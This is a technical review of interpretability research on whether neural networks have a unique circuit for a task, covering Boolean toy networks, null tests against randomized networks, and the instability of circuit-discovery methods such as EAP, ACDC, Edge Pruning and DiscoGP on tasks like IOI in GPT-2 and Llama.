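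The team found "a few" sets of neurons with perfect accuracy but gave no total. Many of these sets were not contained in one another, though two of them could still share the same essential neurons and differ only in unnecessary ones. Each set also allowed several wirings that worked. To keep the comparison manageable, the team used only the most complete wiring for each set and left the others for later.

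### Picking the smallest

Choosing the circuit with the fewest edges did not identify a single circuit. The team found two circuits with the same neurons, the same number of edges and perfect accuracy, but different wiring. The larger lists from 2025 contain 85 and 59 perfect circuits, and nobody has published how many of these would pass a minimality check.

Choosing the smallest working circuit singles out one in some networks, such as the toy network of Hadad and colleagues, where only one working circuit has a single node. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a network where this fails. It is a small version of the model with two identical circuits that Wang and colleagues imagined. The input X is 0 or 1, two nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is A OR B. Minimality rules out {A, B} but leaves {A} and {B}. Swapping A and B doesn't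 change the network, so no criterion that treats them alike can choose between them.

### Inputs the network never saw

A circuit that is right on the four standard inputs may behave quite differently on others. The team tested this by adding random noise to those inputs and by stretching them, for example from (0, 1) to (0, 10), where the right answer is still 1.

Under noise, all the subcircuits began to disagree with the full model, so requiring perfect agreement would have eliminated them all. The two leading subcircuits, #34 and #44, remained hard to separate. On the input (0, 0), #44's raw output seemed to follow the model's more closely, but #34 agreed with the model more often on the final 0 or 1. The stretched inputs didn't separate them either.

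This network had been trained on noisy inputs (standard deviation 0.2). The team repeated the tests on a network trained with almost no noise (0.001). This time the circuits did perform differently, but their ranking depended on the test: #44 withstood noise better than #47, while #47 did better on the stretched inputs. Some subcircuits even outperformed the full model under noise, which counts against their faithfulness. The team's explanation is that training without noise fixes the network's behaviour only at the four standard inputs, and its behaviour on other inputs is largely an accident of training.

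They conclude that matching inputs to outputs is necessary but not sufficient, because for any range of inputs there is a larger one on which the surviving circuits might differ. This argument is a bit weak. It shows only that such testing never finishes, and each extension of the range could still remove a few more circuits. The network with A and B gives a better reason, since {A} and {B} agree on every possible input and no extension could separate them.

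### Matching the values inside

One could also require each neuron in the circuit to have the same value as in the full network. The team compared raw outputs but did not filter circuits this way, and nobody appears to have counted how many circuits would pass.

At most seven of the 85 perfect circuits in the 18-edge XOR network can preserve the value of every hidden neuron they contain. This assumes that every edge affects the neuron it enters on at least one of the four inputs, and that removed contributions never cancel exactly. With everything outside the circuit set to zero, dropping any edge into a neuron then changes that neuron's value, so a circuit has to keep every edge into each hidden neuron it contains. Each neuron in the second hidden layer receives edges from all three in the first, so those three have to stay, along with both inputs. The only remaining choice is which second-layer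 neurons to keep, and there are 2³ − 1 = 7 ways to keep at least one.

At most seven of the 85 circuits could pass. If the output value must match too, only the full network passes. Requiring an exact match shortens the list drastically, but only by forcing almost the whole network into the explanation. More circuits would pass with some tolerance, and the number would depend on how much was allowed.

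### Asking what happens if a neuron changes

Méloux and colleagues treat all these tests as variations on one scheme. An explanation e has to answer questions about the network, and its error is

L(e) = average over questions q of D( network's answer to q, e's answer to q )

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. Ordinary faithfulness asks only what the output is in a normal run. Interventions add questions such as "what would the output be if A were 1?" The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest error, perhaps after counting harmless variants as one. Whether it is depends on the questions and the candidates as well as on the network.

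Their two-copy network shows the effect. If X is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, the candidates give wrong answers at these rates:

| Circuit | Normal run | A set to 0 | A set to 1 | B set to 0 | B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| {A} | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| {B} | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| {A, B} | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the last column, X is 0 and a researcher sets B to 1, so the network outputs 1. The circuit {A} doesn't contain B, so it still outputs 0. Only {A, B} matches the network in every case, and minimality had removed that circuit. The stricter test does yield one answer, but it is the circuit with both routes, which the completeness criterion of Wang and colleagues would also select.

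Adding interventions to the test can never enlarge the set of error-free candidates, but it can shrink the set too far. In a densely connected network, setting almost any neuron to an unusual value will change the output, and a circuit that omits that neuron then fails the test. If every intervention were allowed, the only explanation left would probably be the network itself. A useful test therefore allows only some interventions, but Méloux and colleagues concede that nobody knows in advance which ones will distinguish the routes in a larger network, where a spare route may matter only in some contexts.

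Intervention tests can also leave more than one explanation. In the second XOR network of 2025, 12 mappings from algorithms to neurons correctly predicted the result of every swap, although all 12 were variants of one basic idea.

The LessWrong team changed one neuron at a time. If the neuron was part of the circuit, they changed it in both the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two outputs changed in the same way. If the neuron was outside the circuit, they changed it only in the full model, whose output should not change.

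| Neuron changed | Values from the normal range | Values far outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the circuit | #34 follows the model slightly better than #44 | Most subcircuits pass |
| Outside the circuit | #34 and #44 both pass | All subcircuits fail |

Extreme values did little to separate the circuits. The team suspects that most passed the inside test because tanh flattens out at the extremes, which puts them all in the same flat region. They take the failures on the outside test as a sign that the boundary between a circuit and its surroundings leaks. That may be so, but a large enough push on any connected neuron will leak, and if the values went beyond −1 or 1, no input could make a tanh neuron produce them. The column of normal values is more relevant. #34 is slightly ahead there, but the team thought the margin too small to settle the question.

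### Swapping the whole circuit

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* applies activation patching to an entire subcircuit at once. It compares a clean run with a corrupted run and treats everything outside the circuit as a second component, which gives four tests:

| Test | Run | Values brought in | Good result for the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Corrupted | Clean values inside the circuit | The clean output returns |
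| Necessity | Clean | Corrupted values inside the circuit | The clean output disappears |
| Completeness | Corrupted | Clean values outside the circuit | The clean output does not return |
| Independence | Clean | Corrupted values outside the circuit | The clean output remains |

The sufficiency and independence tests both combine a clean circuit with corrupted surroundings, but if the swaps work as in ordinary activation patching, each test fixes different neurons. The sufficiency test fixes the circuit's own neurons at their clean values, so corrupted signals from outside can't affect them. The independence test is harder to pass because it fixes the outside neurons at their corrupted values, and the circuit has to compute the answer while receiving those values as input.

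On the four standard inputs, several subcircuits had perfect scores for sufficiency, and several did for necessity. Only #34 had the highest score for completeness, and it also had the highest score for independence. This is the strongest support in the series for the idea that a stricter test will leave only one circuit, but it comes from one network and one gate, and a circuit can have the highest score without passing the test. The completeness and independence tests also favour large circuits, since the full network has nothing outside it to interfere, so a fair comparison would need candidates of equal size.

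The team then returned to the wirings they had set aside. All the leading wirings of #34's neurons scored the same, including some that were not contained in one another, so the tests had narrowed the choice of neurons but not of edges. This may be due more to the tests' design than to the network, because the tests swap neuron values without regard to edges, and every wiring of #34 has the same neurons. The team suspects that methods based on activations can't narrow the choice further here and plans to look at the weights instead.

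### Training networks with fewer circuits

Another approach keeps the same test and looks for networks that have fewer circuits to begin with. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a paper for a workshop at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, varied how small networks learn Boolean tasks. The paper reports only a weak link between uniqueness and sparsity methods such as L1 regularization, which penalises the total size of the weights and pushes many towards zero, and orthogonalization, which pushes sets of weights to point in different directions.

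Part of the reason may be that every weight that training pushes to exactly zero leaves an idle edge, which can pad a circuit without changing what it does. Unless researchers discard those edges before counting circuits, a training method could simplify what a network does and still lengthen the list.

Task complexity predicted non-uniqueness much better. As tasks got simpler, networks collapsed to one causal pathway but had more redundant circuits. The paper's abstract gives the direction of these effects but no counts. The direction fits the 2025 Boolean counts, where networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations per gate. A longer list of circuits needn't reflect more mechanisms, since networks trained on the simplest tasks had many circuits that passed the tests but only one causal pathway.

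### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009 Craig Bennett, Michael Miller and George Wolford put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Some brain regions appeared to respond under the standard analysis. A scan involves many measurements, and unless the analysis corrects for that, some will show an apparent response by chance.

Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has the same problem, and they collect cases in which methods returned convincing explanations of networks with random weights. For example, maps of the important parts of an image can still look plausible after researchers randomise the network, and sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features, find seemingly meaningful features in untrained transformers. The untrained Boolean networks of the 2025 study belong here too. The proposed remedy is a null test:

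1. Apply the method to the trained network and record how well the explanation fits, as a score T.
2. Make B randomised versions of the network with the same architecture, apply the same method to each, and record their scores.
3. Compute p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least T) / (B + 1).

With 100 random networks (B = 100), the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. If seven of them do as well as the trained network, the p-value is 8/101, or about 0.08. Researchers can randomise all the weights, randomise only one block of layers, or use a partly trained network, and each choice tests a different claim.

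They tried this on probing, which trains a simple classifier to read some property off a network's activations. In BERT, an older language model, probes for whether a film review was positive beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but didn't reliably beat probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers. The other layers can still contain grammatical information, since much of it is already in the representations of single words and survives a pass through random layers. The null test measures what training added beyond that.

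Nobody has yet published such a test for a count of circuits, and its effect would depend on the score, T. If T is how well the best circuit agrees with its own network, a complete search gives every network the top score, because every network contains itself as a perfect circuit. All 100 random networks would tie with the trained one, so p would be 101/101 = 1 and none of the 85 circuits would count as a discovery. If T is accuracy on XOR instead, hardly any random network should do well, so p would be small. But all 85 circuits have perfect accuracy and would get the same p-value, so the test would not remove any of them.

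A null test can't distinguish between circuits that tie. It is more informative with a limit on size, for example if T is the accuracy of the best circuit with at most eight edges. A random network would then have to match the trained one using a circuit within the same limit. Shi and colleagues had made a related comparison between published circuits and random ones, but they drew the random circuits from the trained model itself. Their comparison shows that a circuit is better than an arbitrary piece of that model, but it doesn't show whether the same search would have succeeded in an untrained one. Neither comparison measures how much a search's results vary from run to run. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) examines this variation for EAP-IG.

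The number of circuits could itself be the score. One would collect random networks that happen to compute XOR, count the perfect circuits in each, and see how often the count reaches 85. If it often does, the 85 circuits still pass, but their number isn't evidence of anything the network learned. The Boolean study gave no counts for random networks, so the p-value for 85 is unknown. Counting would take little compute in networks this small, though finding enough random ones that compute XOR might take a while.

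## From late 2025: one method returns different circuits when irrelevant details change

Since researchers can't count every circuit in a language model the way they did in the Boolean networks, they can instead run the same search several times, changing a detail that shouldn't matter, and compare the circuits it returns. If the circuits differ, the search is unstable. The network may also have several mechanisms, depending on why the circuits differ.

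Suppose a search can keep only one of two edges, a and b, and keeps a in one run and b in the next. Sampling noise could cause this. If edge a has a slightly larger average effect than b, but the effects vary from prompt to prompt, b will sometimes rank first in a small sample. With enough prompts, the search would always keep a.

The search may also be choosing arbitrarily between edges, which more prompts wouldn't fix. If either edge is enough on its own, as with the OR gate that ACDC failed on in 2023, which one stays depends on something unrelated to the model, such as which edge the search tests first.

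The task may instead be mixed, so that a matters in sentences of one form and b in sentences of another. The result then depends on the mix of sentences, and searching each form separately would show whether this is the explanation. A mixed task involves two mechanisms that handle different inputs. Only an arbitrary choice between redundant edges implies that the network can handle the same input in two ways.

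### Scores that vary from prompt to prompt

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard took up the instability of these searches in October 2025 in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They start from the score of a single edge e on a single prompt x with corrupted twin x′:

S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, with e's value from x′) − Y(x, with e's own value)

Here Y is a measure of the output, such as the logit difference. A search needs the average of S over all prompts in the task, but it can only compute the average over a sample. If the scores have standard deviation σ, the average over n independent prompts has a standard error of σ/√n.

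An edge's coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of its scores divided by the size of their mean, which allows comparison between edges. For IOI in GPT-2 small, exact patching often gave a CV of about 0.5, while EAP, the gradient estimate, often gave a CV above 1. Averaging over 100 prompts leaves a standard error of 5% of the mean when the CV is 0.5, and 10% when it is 1. An edge far above the cut-off will stay in the circuit despite this error, but two edges whose true averages differ by a few percent can easily swap ranks.

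Some of this variation may be systematic. An edge that scores 3 on half the sentences and 1 on the other half has a mean of 2, a standard deviation of 1 and a CV of 0.5, even if the form of the sentence fully determines the score. A CV over the whole dataset can't distinguish an erratic edge from one that matters mainly for part of the task.

### Drawing the prompts again

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard then examined whole circuits, using EAP-IG on the IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than tasks. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B (a Meta model with about a billion parameters) and its instruction-tuned version.

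They changed the data in three ways. For the bootstrap, a standard statistical technique, they drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement, so that some prompts appeared more than once and others not at all. They also made entirely new datasets with the same kind of generator, and they reworded the prompts, except for verb agreement. The table gives the average IoU between pairs of circuits, followed by the circuit error, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model give different answers:

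| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 (error 0.11) | 0.88 (0.03) | 0.89 (0.01) |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 (0.66) | 0.86 (0.15) | 0.88 (0.16) |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 (0.69) | 0.76 (0.22) | 0.74 (0.18) |
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 (0.21) | 0.74 (0.24) | 0.64 (0.22) |
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 (0.21) | 0.51 (0.18) | 0.85 (0.17) |
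| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 (0.08) | 1.00 (0.06) | – |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 (0.80) | 0.80 (0.77) | – |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 (0.75) | 0.77 (0.74) | – |

They conclude that a circuit from a single dataset is statistically unreliable. This seems right as advice to researchers, but several rows have little bearing on whether a network contains several faithful circuits. The bootstrap circuits for IOI in the two Llama models differ from one another, but they aren't faithful, since they disagree with the model on about two thirds of the prompts. The Llama circuits for verb agreement fail under every condition. The perfect overlap for verb agreement in GPT-2 small is less impressive than it looks because that circuit is a single edge.

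IOI in GPT-2 small is more informative, with an error of 0.11 and an average overlap (IoU) of 0.67. The circuits have about 20 edges, so at that overlap two circuits typically share about 16. Sampling noise near the cut-off could produce this moderate variation.

The bootstrap gave lower overlap than new datasets did, which is strange because a new dataset of the same size contains just as much sampling noise, so its circuits should vary at least as much. The error for IOI in Llama also fell from 0.66 to 0.15. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts' content than to sampling noise. A simpler explanation is that the conditions differed in some other way, such as the number of prompts.

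They also noticed that the overlaps in GPT-2 small sometimes cluster around several values instead of one. They take this as a sign that the search alternates between incompatible circuits that meet the criteria equally well. But a single edge could cause the same pattern. If the edge that connects a branch to the rest of the circuit sometimes falls below the cut-off, the whole branch can drop out with it, which would produce two groups of circuits, one with the branch and one without. To decide between these explanations, one would have to compare the faithfulness of the groups.

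### Keeping the data and changing the settings

The experiment that varied the method's settings comes closer to showing that equally faithful circuits can differ. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard kept the data fixed and compared seven configurations, which differed in the gradient method, how they combined scores, and the kind of ablation. For Greater-Than in Llama Instruct, one configuration returned 28 edges with an error of 0.19, and another 10 edges with an error of 0.20. The two circuits shared three edges, giving an IoU of 0.086, when the maximum possible for circuits of those sizes was 0.36. For IOI in GPT-2 small, a circuit of 20 edges with an error of 0.11 and one of five edges with an error of 0.10 shared a single edge.

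However, the errors look suspiciously uniform. In Llama Instruct, five of the seven Greater-Than circuits have the same error and KL divergence to two digits, although those five range from 10 to 23 edges. On IOI in the same model, five circuits with three to 12 edges all have an error of 0.69 and identical KL divergences. All ten were tested by replacing the missing edges with values from corrupted prompts, and the scores change when averages are used instead. The scores may depend almost entirely on these replacement values and very little on the circuits. An empty circuit would be the obvious control, but the comparison doesn't include one.

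In a further experiment, they made the corrupted input by adding random noise to the token embeddings, at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits varied most at a strength of about 0.2. Circuits found at different strengths may differ because a component may respond to strong noise but not to weak noise.

They ask other researchers to report the average overlap between circuits under bootstrap resampling and the CV of the circuit error. They also ask them to justify their settings, check how much the circuit depends on those settings, and try a range of corruptions. They caution that IoU counts all edges equally, so it could hide a stable core surrounded by edges that vary.

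### New names for EAP, a new order for ACDC

Chen and colleagues made much smaller changes in experiments on IOI in GPT-2 small. For EAP, they changed only the names in the prompts, for example from John and Mary to Alice and Bob. EAP is deterministic, yet different names gave different circuits, and the overlap between circuits fell as the researchers kept more edges.

By chance alone, the overlap would rise with circuit size. Two random sets of 100 edges from this graph have an expected IoU of 0.15%, and two sets of 1,000 have 1.6%. The observed overlap probably falls because a few edges have scores well above the rest, while a lower cut-off lands among many edges with almost equal scores, where a slight change reorders them.

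Chen and colleagues argue that if IOI had one privileged mechanism, its circuit shouldn't depend on the names. This argument depends on EAP recovering mechanisms reliably, but they report that EAP's circuits perform poorly on this task, and much worse than ACDC's at the same size. Changing the names also changes the sample of prompts, so a noisy estimate could produce different circuits even if the network had exactly one.

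With unlimited prompts, EAP would settle on a single ranking of edges even if the network contained two complete circuits. Agreement between EAP runs is therefore no evidence that a circuit is unique. If the runs disagree, that is only weak evidence that the network contains more than one.

The ACDC experiment excludes sampling noise. Nothing in the model determines which head of a layer ACDC should test first. Chen and colleagues shuffled the heads within each layer and left everything else alone, including the threshold of 0.00398:

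| Ablation | Average edges per circuit | Edges in every run | Edges in any run | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resample | 353 | 174 | 608 | 90.75% |
| Zero | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 87.5% |

About half of an average circuit appears in every run with resample ablation, but only about a seventh does with zero ablation. The ratio of edges in every run to edges in any run (29% and 4%, respectively) is a stricter measure than the IoU of two circuits, because each extra run can only shrink the common set and enlarge the total. An edge that each run independently kept with 90% probability would have only a 35% chance of appearing in all ten runs.

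Redundancy would explain these results well, since which of two interchangeable edges ACDC keeps depends on the order in which it tests them. Two of the three name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, are in the same layer, so the testing order could affect them.

But the order can matter even without redundancy, because the effect of removing an edge depends on which edges have already been removed. An edge close to the threshold may be kept in one order and removed in another, even though it makes a small contribution of its own in both. One could distinguish this from redundancy by swapping the edges unique to one run for those unique to another and checking whether performance holds.

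The results also don't establish that the circuits are equally faithful. Average accuracy doesn't show how much the runs differed, and accuracy only requires the right name to score higher than the wrong one.

### Training for the answer or for the whole distribution

Edge Pruning, a method from 2024, learns which edges to keep. It gives each edge an adjustable number that controls how likely it is to stay on, and tunes all the numbers together by gradient descent. The random seed sets their starting values and the noise the method adds during training, so two seeds can lead to different circuits in the same model.

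The original method trains the circuit to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, as measured by KL divergence. Chen and colleagues compared this with a narrower target that concerns only the answer to the task:

| Task | Target | Average edges | Lowest IoU of any pair | Edges in every run | Edges in any run | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Answer | 320 | 0.064 | 35 | 644 | 98.65% |
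| IOI | Whole distribution | 499 | 0.340 | 226 | 787 | 96.95% |
| Docstring | Answer | 1,749 | 0.109 | 329 | 3,241 | 99.75% |
| Docstring | Whole distribution | 3,428 | 0.344 | 1,570 | 5,512 | 88.25% |

On IOI, the least similar pair has an IoU of 0.064 under the answer target and 0.340 under the whole-distribution target. Random sets of these sizes would have an IoU below 0.01, so little of the overlap is due to chance.

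The stricter target rules out circuits that get the answer right but distort the probabilities of other words, and the circuits that remain are more alike. Some of the variety under the answer target therefore comes from how little that target requires.

It is unclear how far the stricter target goes towards a unique explanation of IOI. Chen and colleagues suspect that it makes the search keep edges that preserve the rest of the distribution but have little to do with the task, so that the agreement is only apparent.

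Their figures are compatible with this. On IOI, 35 edges appear in every run when circuits are trained on the answer, and 226 do when they are trained on the whole distribution. Outside this common core, circuits trained on the whole distribution vary almost as much as those trained on the answer. An average circuit trained on the answer has 285 of the 609 edges that appear in some runs but not all, and one trained on the whole distribution has 273 of 561. The pattern is the same on Docstring, with 1,420 of 2,912 such edges under the answer target and about 1,858 of 3,942 under the whole-distribution target. This comparison assumes that both targets had the same number of runs, and it can't show whether the larger core helps with the task.

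Accuracy was lower under the whole-distribution target, by more than 11 points on Docstring, so a circuit that does well on one target won't necessarily do well on the other.

The variation between seeds looks more like an arbitrary result of the training process, and is unlikely to be sampling noise in the prompts. Some of it could still come from poor solutions that longer training would remove. The same paper also runs a search that explicitly penalises overlap, which is a more direct way to look for alternatives.

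### Whether IOI is one task

IOI sentences come in two orders, though researchers usually treat them as a single task. In the usual example about Mary and John, the receiver's name comes first. This order is called ABBA, where A is the receiver and B is the giver. If the sentence starts "When John and Mary" instead, the order is BABA. A search that averages over both orders may combine two mechanisms.

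Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoided the average by tracing a separate circuit for every prompt. They combined the two orders with 15 wordings and made 100 sentences of each kind, 3,000 in all, and used those that the model completed correctly. Their method, ACC++, works from a single run of the model:

1. Find the components that directly raise the score of the right name.
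2. For each attention head among them, find a small set of incoming signals whose removal would push the head's attention below a threshold.
3. Trace those signals to the earlier components that wrote them, and repeat the process for any attention heads among these.

They then grouped the circuits by overlap. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into an ABBA family and a BABA family. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits grouped by wording instead. Gemma-2 2B, a larger model from Google, showed neither pattern clearly. Its circuits for sentences from the same template were hardly more alike than circuits from the whole dataset.

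The families were most distinct when Franco and colleagues recorded which signal each edge carried, and less distinct when they compared only nodes or edges. Name mover 9.9 belongs to the representative circuits of both families in GPT-2 small, but it receives very different signals in each. In BABA sentences, the receiver is the second name of the pair, and the signals seem to mark it as the second item. In ABBA sentences, the head seems to rely on more general cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. Conversely, head 3.2 in the BABA circuit and head 4.7 in the ABBA circuit receive closely matching signals. Comparing only edges would miss both the difference in how 9.9 is used and the similarity between 3.2 and 4.7.

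Franco and colleagues propose that such families explain part of the instability that Méloux, Portet and Peyrard found. This is plausible for GPT-2 small, but they didn't test it by running EAP-IG on each family separately. A changing mix should also have only a modest effect, since a bootstrap sample of 100 sentences from an evenly split set will usually contain between 45 and 55 of each order. A mixed task could cause more instability indirectly, because an edge that is essential for half the sentences and useless for the rest gets a middling average score. That may put it near the cut-off, where sampling noise determines whether it is included. A changing mix can't explain the ACDC results, in which only the order of the heads changed.

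### Testing for a mixture by swapping circuits

One test for a mixed task is to find a circuit on one kind of prompt and run it on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, first tried this on mixtures they had made themselves. One combined addition with entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and has to name the object in one of them. They searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with EAP-IG and kept the top 5% of edges:

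| Prompts used for the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |

The circuit from the mixture does both tasks at least as well as the specialised circuits. Of its edges, 28% belong to both specialised circuits, 15% only to the one for addition, 55% only to the one for entity binding, and 2% to neither. Its faithfulness scores alone would give a researcher no reason to suspect that it combined two mechanisms.

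Rai and colleagues then looked for mixtures within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the subject matter, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. A circuit failed to transfer if it fell short of the other variant's own circuit by more than a noise floor. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven. Among the IOI pairs, both transferred in three, only one in 14, and neither in four.

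The one-way results are ambiguous because the circuit for a harder variant may contain the circuit for an easier one. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are better evidence of different mechanisms. All seven come from IOI or entity binding, and none from addition or continuing a repeated sequence.

Edge overlap poorly predicted these outcomes. The median IoU was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. Two circuits of equal size with an IoU of 0.54 share about 70% of their edges, so even circuits that transferred both ways differed in nearly a third of their edges. A mixed task is a poor explanation for the differences between these circuits, which could come from idle edges, sampling noise or an arbitrary choice.

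Rai and colleagues estimated the noise floor by resampling the test prompts, so it accounts for chance variation in measuring a circuit's faithfulness but not in finding the circuit. A stricter control would be to repeat the search on fresh prompts of the same variant and measure how often the resulting circuits fail on each other's prompts.

They also tried to detect mixtures without labels by grouping prompts with similar edge scores and finding a circuit for each group. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit had transferred, the grouping largely separated the two variants. In four of them, the circuits clearly specialised in different variants, while random groups of prompts showed a boundary in two. For the other 129 pairs, grouping by edge scores was not consistently more informative than random grouping.

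## May 2026: searching deliberately for circuits that share few edges

In the experiments on instability, changing the seed, the order or the names produced different circuits as a side effect. Chen and colleagues searched for different circuits deliberately in their ICML 2026 paper. They found one circuit for a task, penalized the use of its edges, and ran the search again. They conclude that a language model can have many circuits for one task, each faithful, sparse and complete, with almost no edges in common. They call the opposite view, that each function has a unique or nearly unique mechanism, the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis.

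The ICML page for Chen and colleagues' paper has no reviews, and nobody appears to have published a direct reply. But the paper includes detailed tables for every circuit, so readers can check several of its claims by arithmetic.

### A price on edges already used

The search builds on DiscoGP, which Yu, Niu and colleagues introduced in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2025) to find self-contained units they call sheaves. A sheaf has to do the task with every other edge set to zero. The method uses zeros because values from a corrupted prompt still hold much of the original information, such as the grammar of the sentence, and this would help the circuit do the task. However, Wang and colleagues had found that setting values to zero, known as zero ablation, gives noisy results.

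Like Edge Pruning, DiscoGP learns an adjustable number l_e for each edge e. At each training step it computes

s_e = σ( (l_e − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / T )

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, U₁ and U₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and T is a temperature. The edge is on if s_e is above 0.5. With this particular noise, an edge is on with probability σ(l_e), which is 88% for l_e = 2, 50% for l_e = 0 and 12% for l_e = −2. A switch that is either on or off has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so the method uses the slope of s_e instead.

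The numbers l_e change so as to lower a total loss:

L = L_fidelity + λₛ · L_sparsity + λ_c · L_complete + λₒ · L_overlap

The fidelity term rewards the right answer. The sparsity term is the average of σ(l_e) over all edges, in other words the expected share of edges that are on. The completeness term pushes the rest of the model to fail at the task once the sheaf is gone. These three come from DiscoGP. Chen and colleagues added the last term:

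L_overlap = (1/|E|) · Σ σ(l_e), summed over the edges of earlier sheaves

Here |E| is the number of edges in the whole graph. An edge that was in an earlier sheaf is penalized twice, once for being on and once for being reused. If λₒ is twice λₛ, reusing an edge adds three times as much penalty as using a new one. The search will still keep a reused edge if removing it would worsen the other terms more.

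### Two IOI circuits with 96 edges in common

The best-known result is a pair of sheaves for IOI in GPT-2 small, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both score 100%, and they share 96 edges out of 2,351, for an IoU of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues found similar pairs for Docstring and for several tasks from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar:

| Task | Accuracy of the two sheaves | Edge IoU | Edge IoU without the penalty | Edge IoU expected by chance | Node IoU |
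|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 18.5% | 1.9% | 64.2% |
| BLiMP | 96.8%, 92.6% | 5.1% | 26.4% | 1.2% | 66.9% |
| Gender ("Margaret is describing herself") | 96.0%, 95.3% | 6.2% | 21.0% | 1.2% | 62.1% |
| Number ("herself", not "themselves") | 98.0%, 91.3% | 5.3% | 21.1% | 1.0% | 61.4% |
| Determiner and noun ("these eyes") | 100%, 96.2% | 5.8% | 22.8% | 0.7% | 55.3% |
| Same, irregular noun | 100%, 99.0% | 6.2% | 19.7% | 0.6% | 49.0% |
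| Same, with an adjective | 98.5%, 97.0% | 7.5% | 23.5% | 1.1% | 67.2% |
| Same, irregular noun and adjective | 100%, 99.0% | 6.4% | 25.9% | 1.2% | 71.8% |
| Docstring | 98.9%, 100% | 11.0% | 21.3% | 1.6% | 93.0% |

The chance column isn't from the paper. It is calculated from circuit sizes, using the pair's sizes for IOI and the average size of the method's sheaves for the other tasks.

The overlap is low but well above chance, although Chen and colleagues describe it as close to what one would expect by chance. For IOI, the two sheaves share 96 edges, while random sets of the same sizes would share about 46, give or take six or seven. On the other tasks, the overlap is roughly four to ten times the chance level.

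Some overlap beyond chance is unsurprising, since both circuits have to connect the input to the output. In the IOI pair whose edges are distributed least similarly across the layers, the two sheaves overlap mostly in the early layers and hardly at all in the middle and late ones.

The sheaves also use most of the model's components. The two for IOI contain 68% and 73% of the nodes, so they are sparse only in their edges. Their node IoU is 64.2%, compared with an edge IoU of 4.1%, but two random selections of nodes of that size would already have an IoU of about 54%. Chen and colleagues take the contrast to mean that the sheaves differ in how information flows between components, rather than in which components they use. This is a fair description of the structure, but it leaves open whether the different routes carry different information.

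Two ordinary runs of DiscoGP, with different seeds and no penalty, find circuits with an IoU of 18.5% on IOI. Chen and colleagues warn that a researcher could mistake this overlap for stability, even though the same model also contains circuits with an IoU of 4.1% at the same accuracy. The warning seems right, because a deliberate search shows more about the range of possible circuits than a few repeated runs do.

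The 4.1% is an extreme, though. The paper's layer-by-layer comparison describes its IOI example as the pair with the least overlap. In a separate series of twenty searches with the penalty, the first two IOI sheaves share 213 of 1,654 edges, an IoU of 12.9%. For the other tasks, the first two sheaves in the corresponding series have IoUs between 12% and 18%. So the penalty doesn't reliably reduce overlap to the levels in the table, at least not on the second search.

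### Each circuit's absence also disables the other

Chen and colleagues distinguish their result from the backup heads of 2022 and the Hydra effect of 2023, in which spare components become active only after the model is damaged. They argue that their sheaves are all present and active when the model runs normally.

The sheaves' accuracy can't show that the model normally uses them, because each sheaf ran with more than 96% of the model's edges set to zero. As with the backup heads, evidence of normal use would have to come from runs of the intact model.

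When the researchers removed the 1,158 edges of one IOI sheaf from the full model, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about the level of guessing, even though 1,193 of the other sheaf's 1,289 edges remained. This is puzzling because, if the two sheaves were independent routes to the answer, the model should still have been able to use the second.

B may need the 96 edges it shares with A. Or it may work only when all other edges are set to zero, and the thousands of edges left over from the rest of the model interfere with it. Running B without the 96 shared edges, and with everything else set to zero, would show which explanation is right. Under either explanation, the two sheaves don't resemble the imaginary model of Wang and colleagues, where either of two complete circuits is enough.

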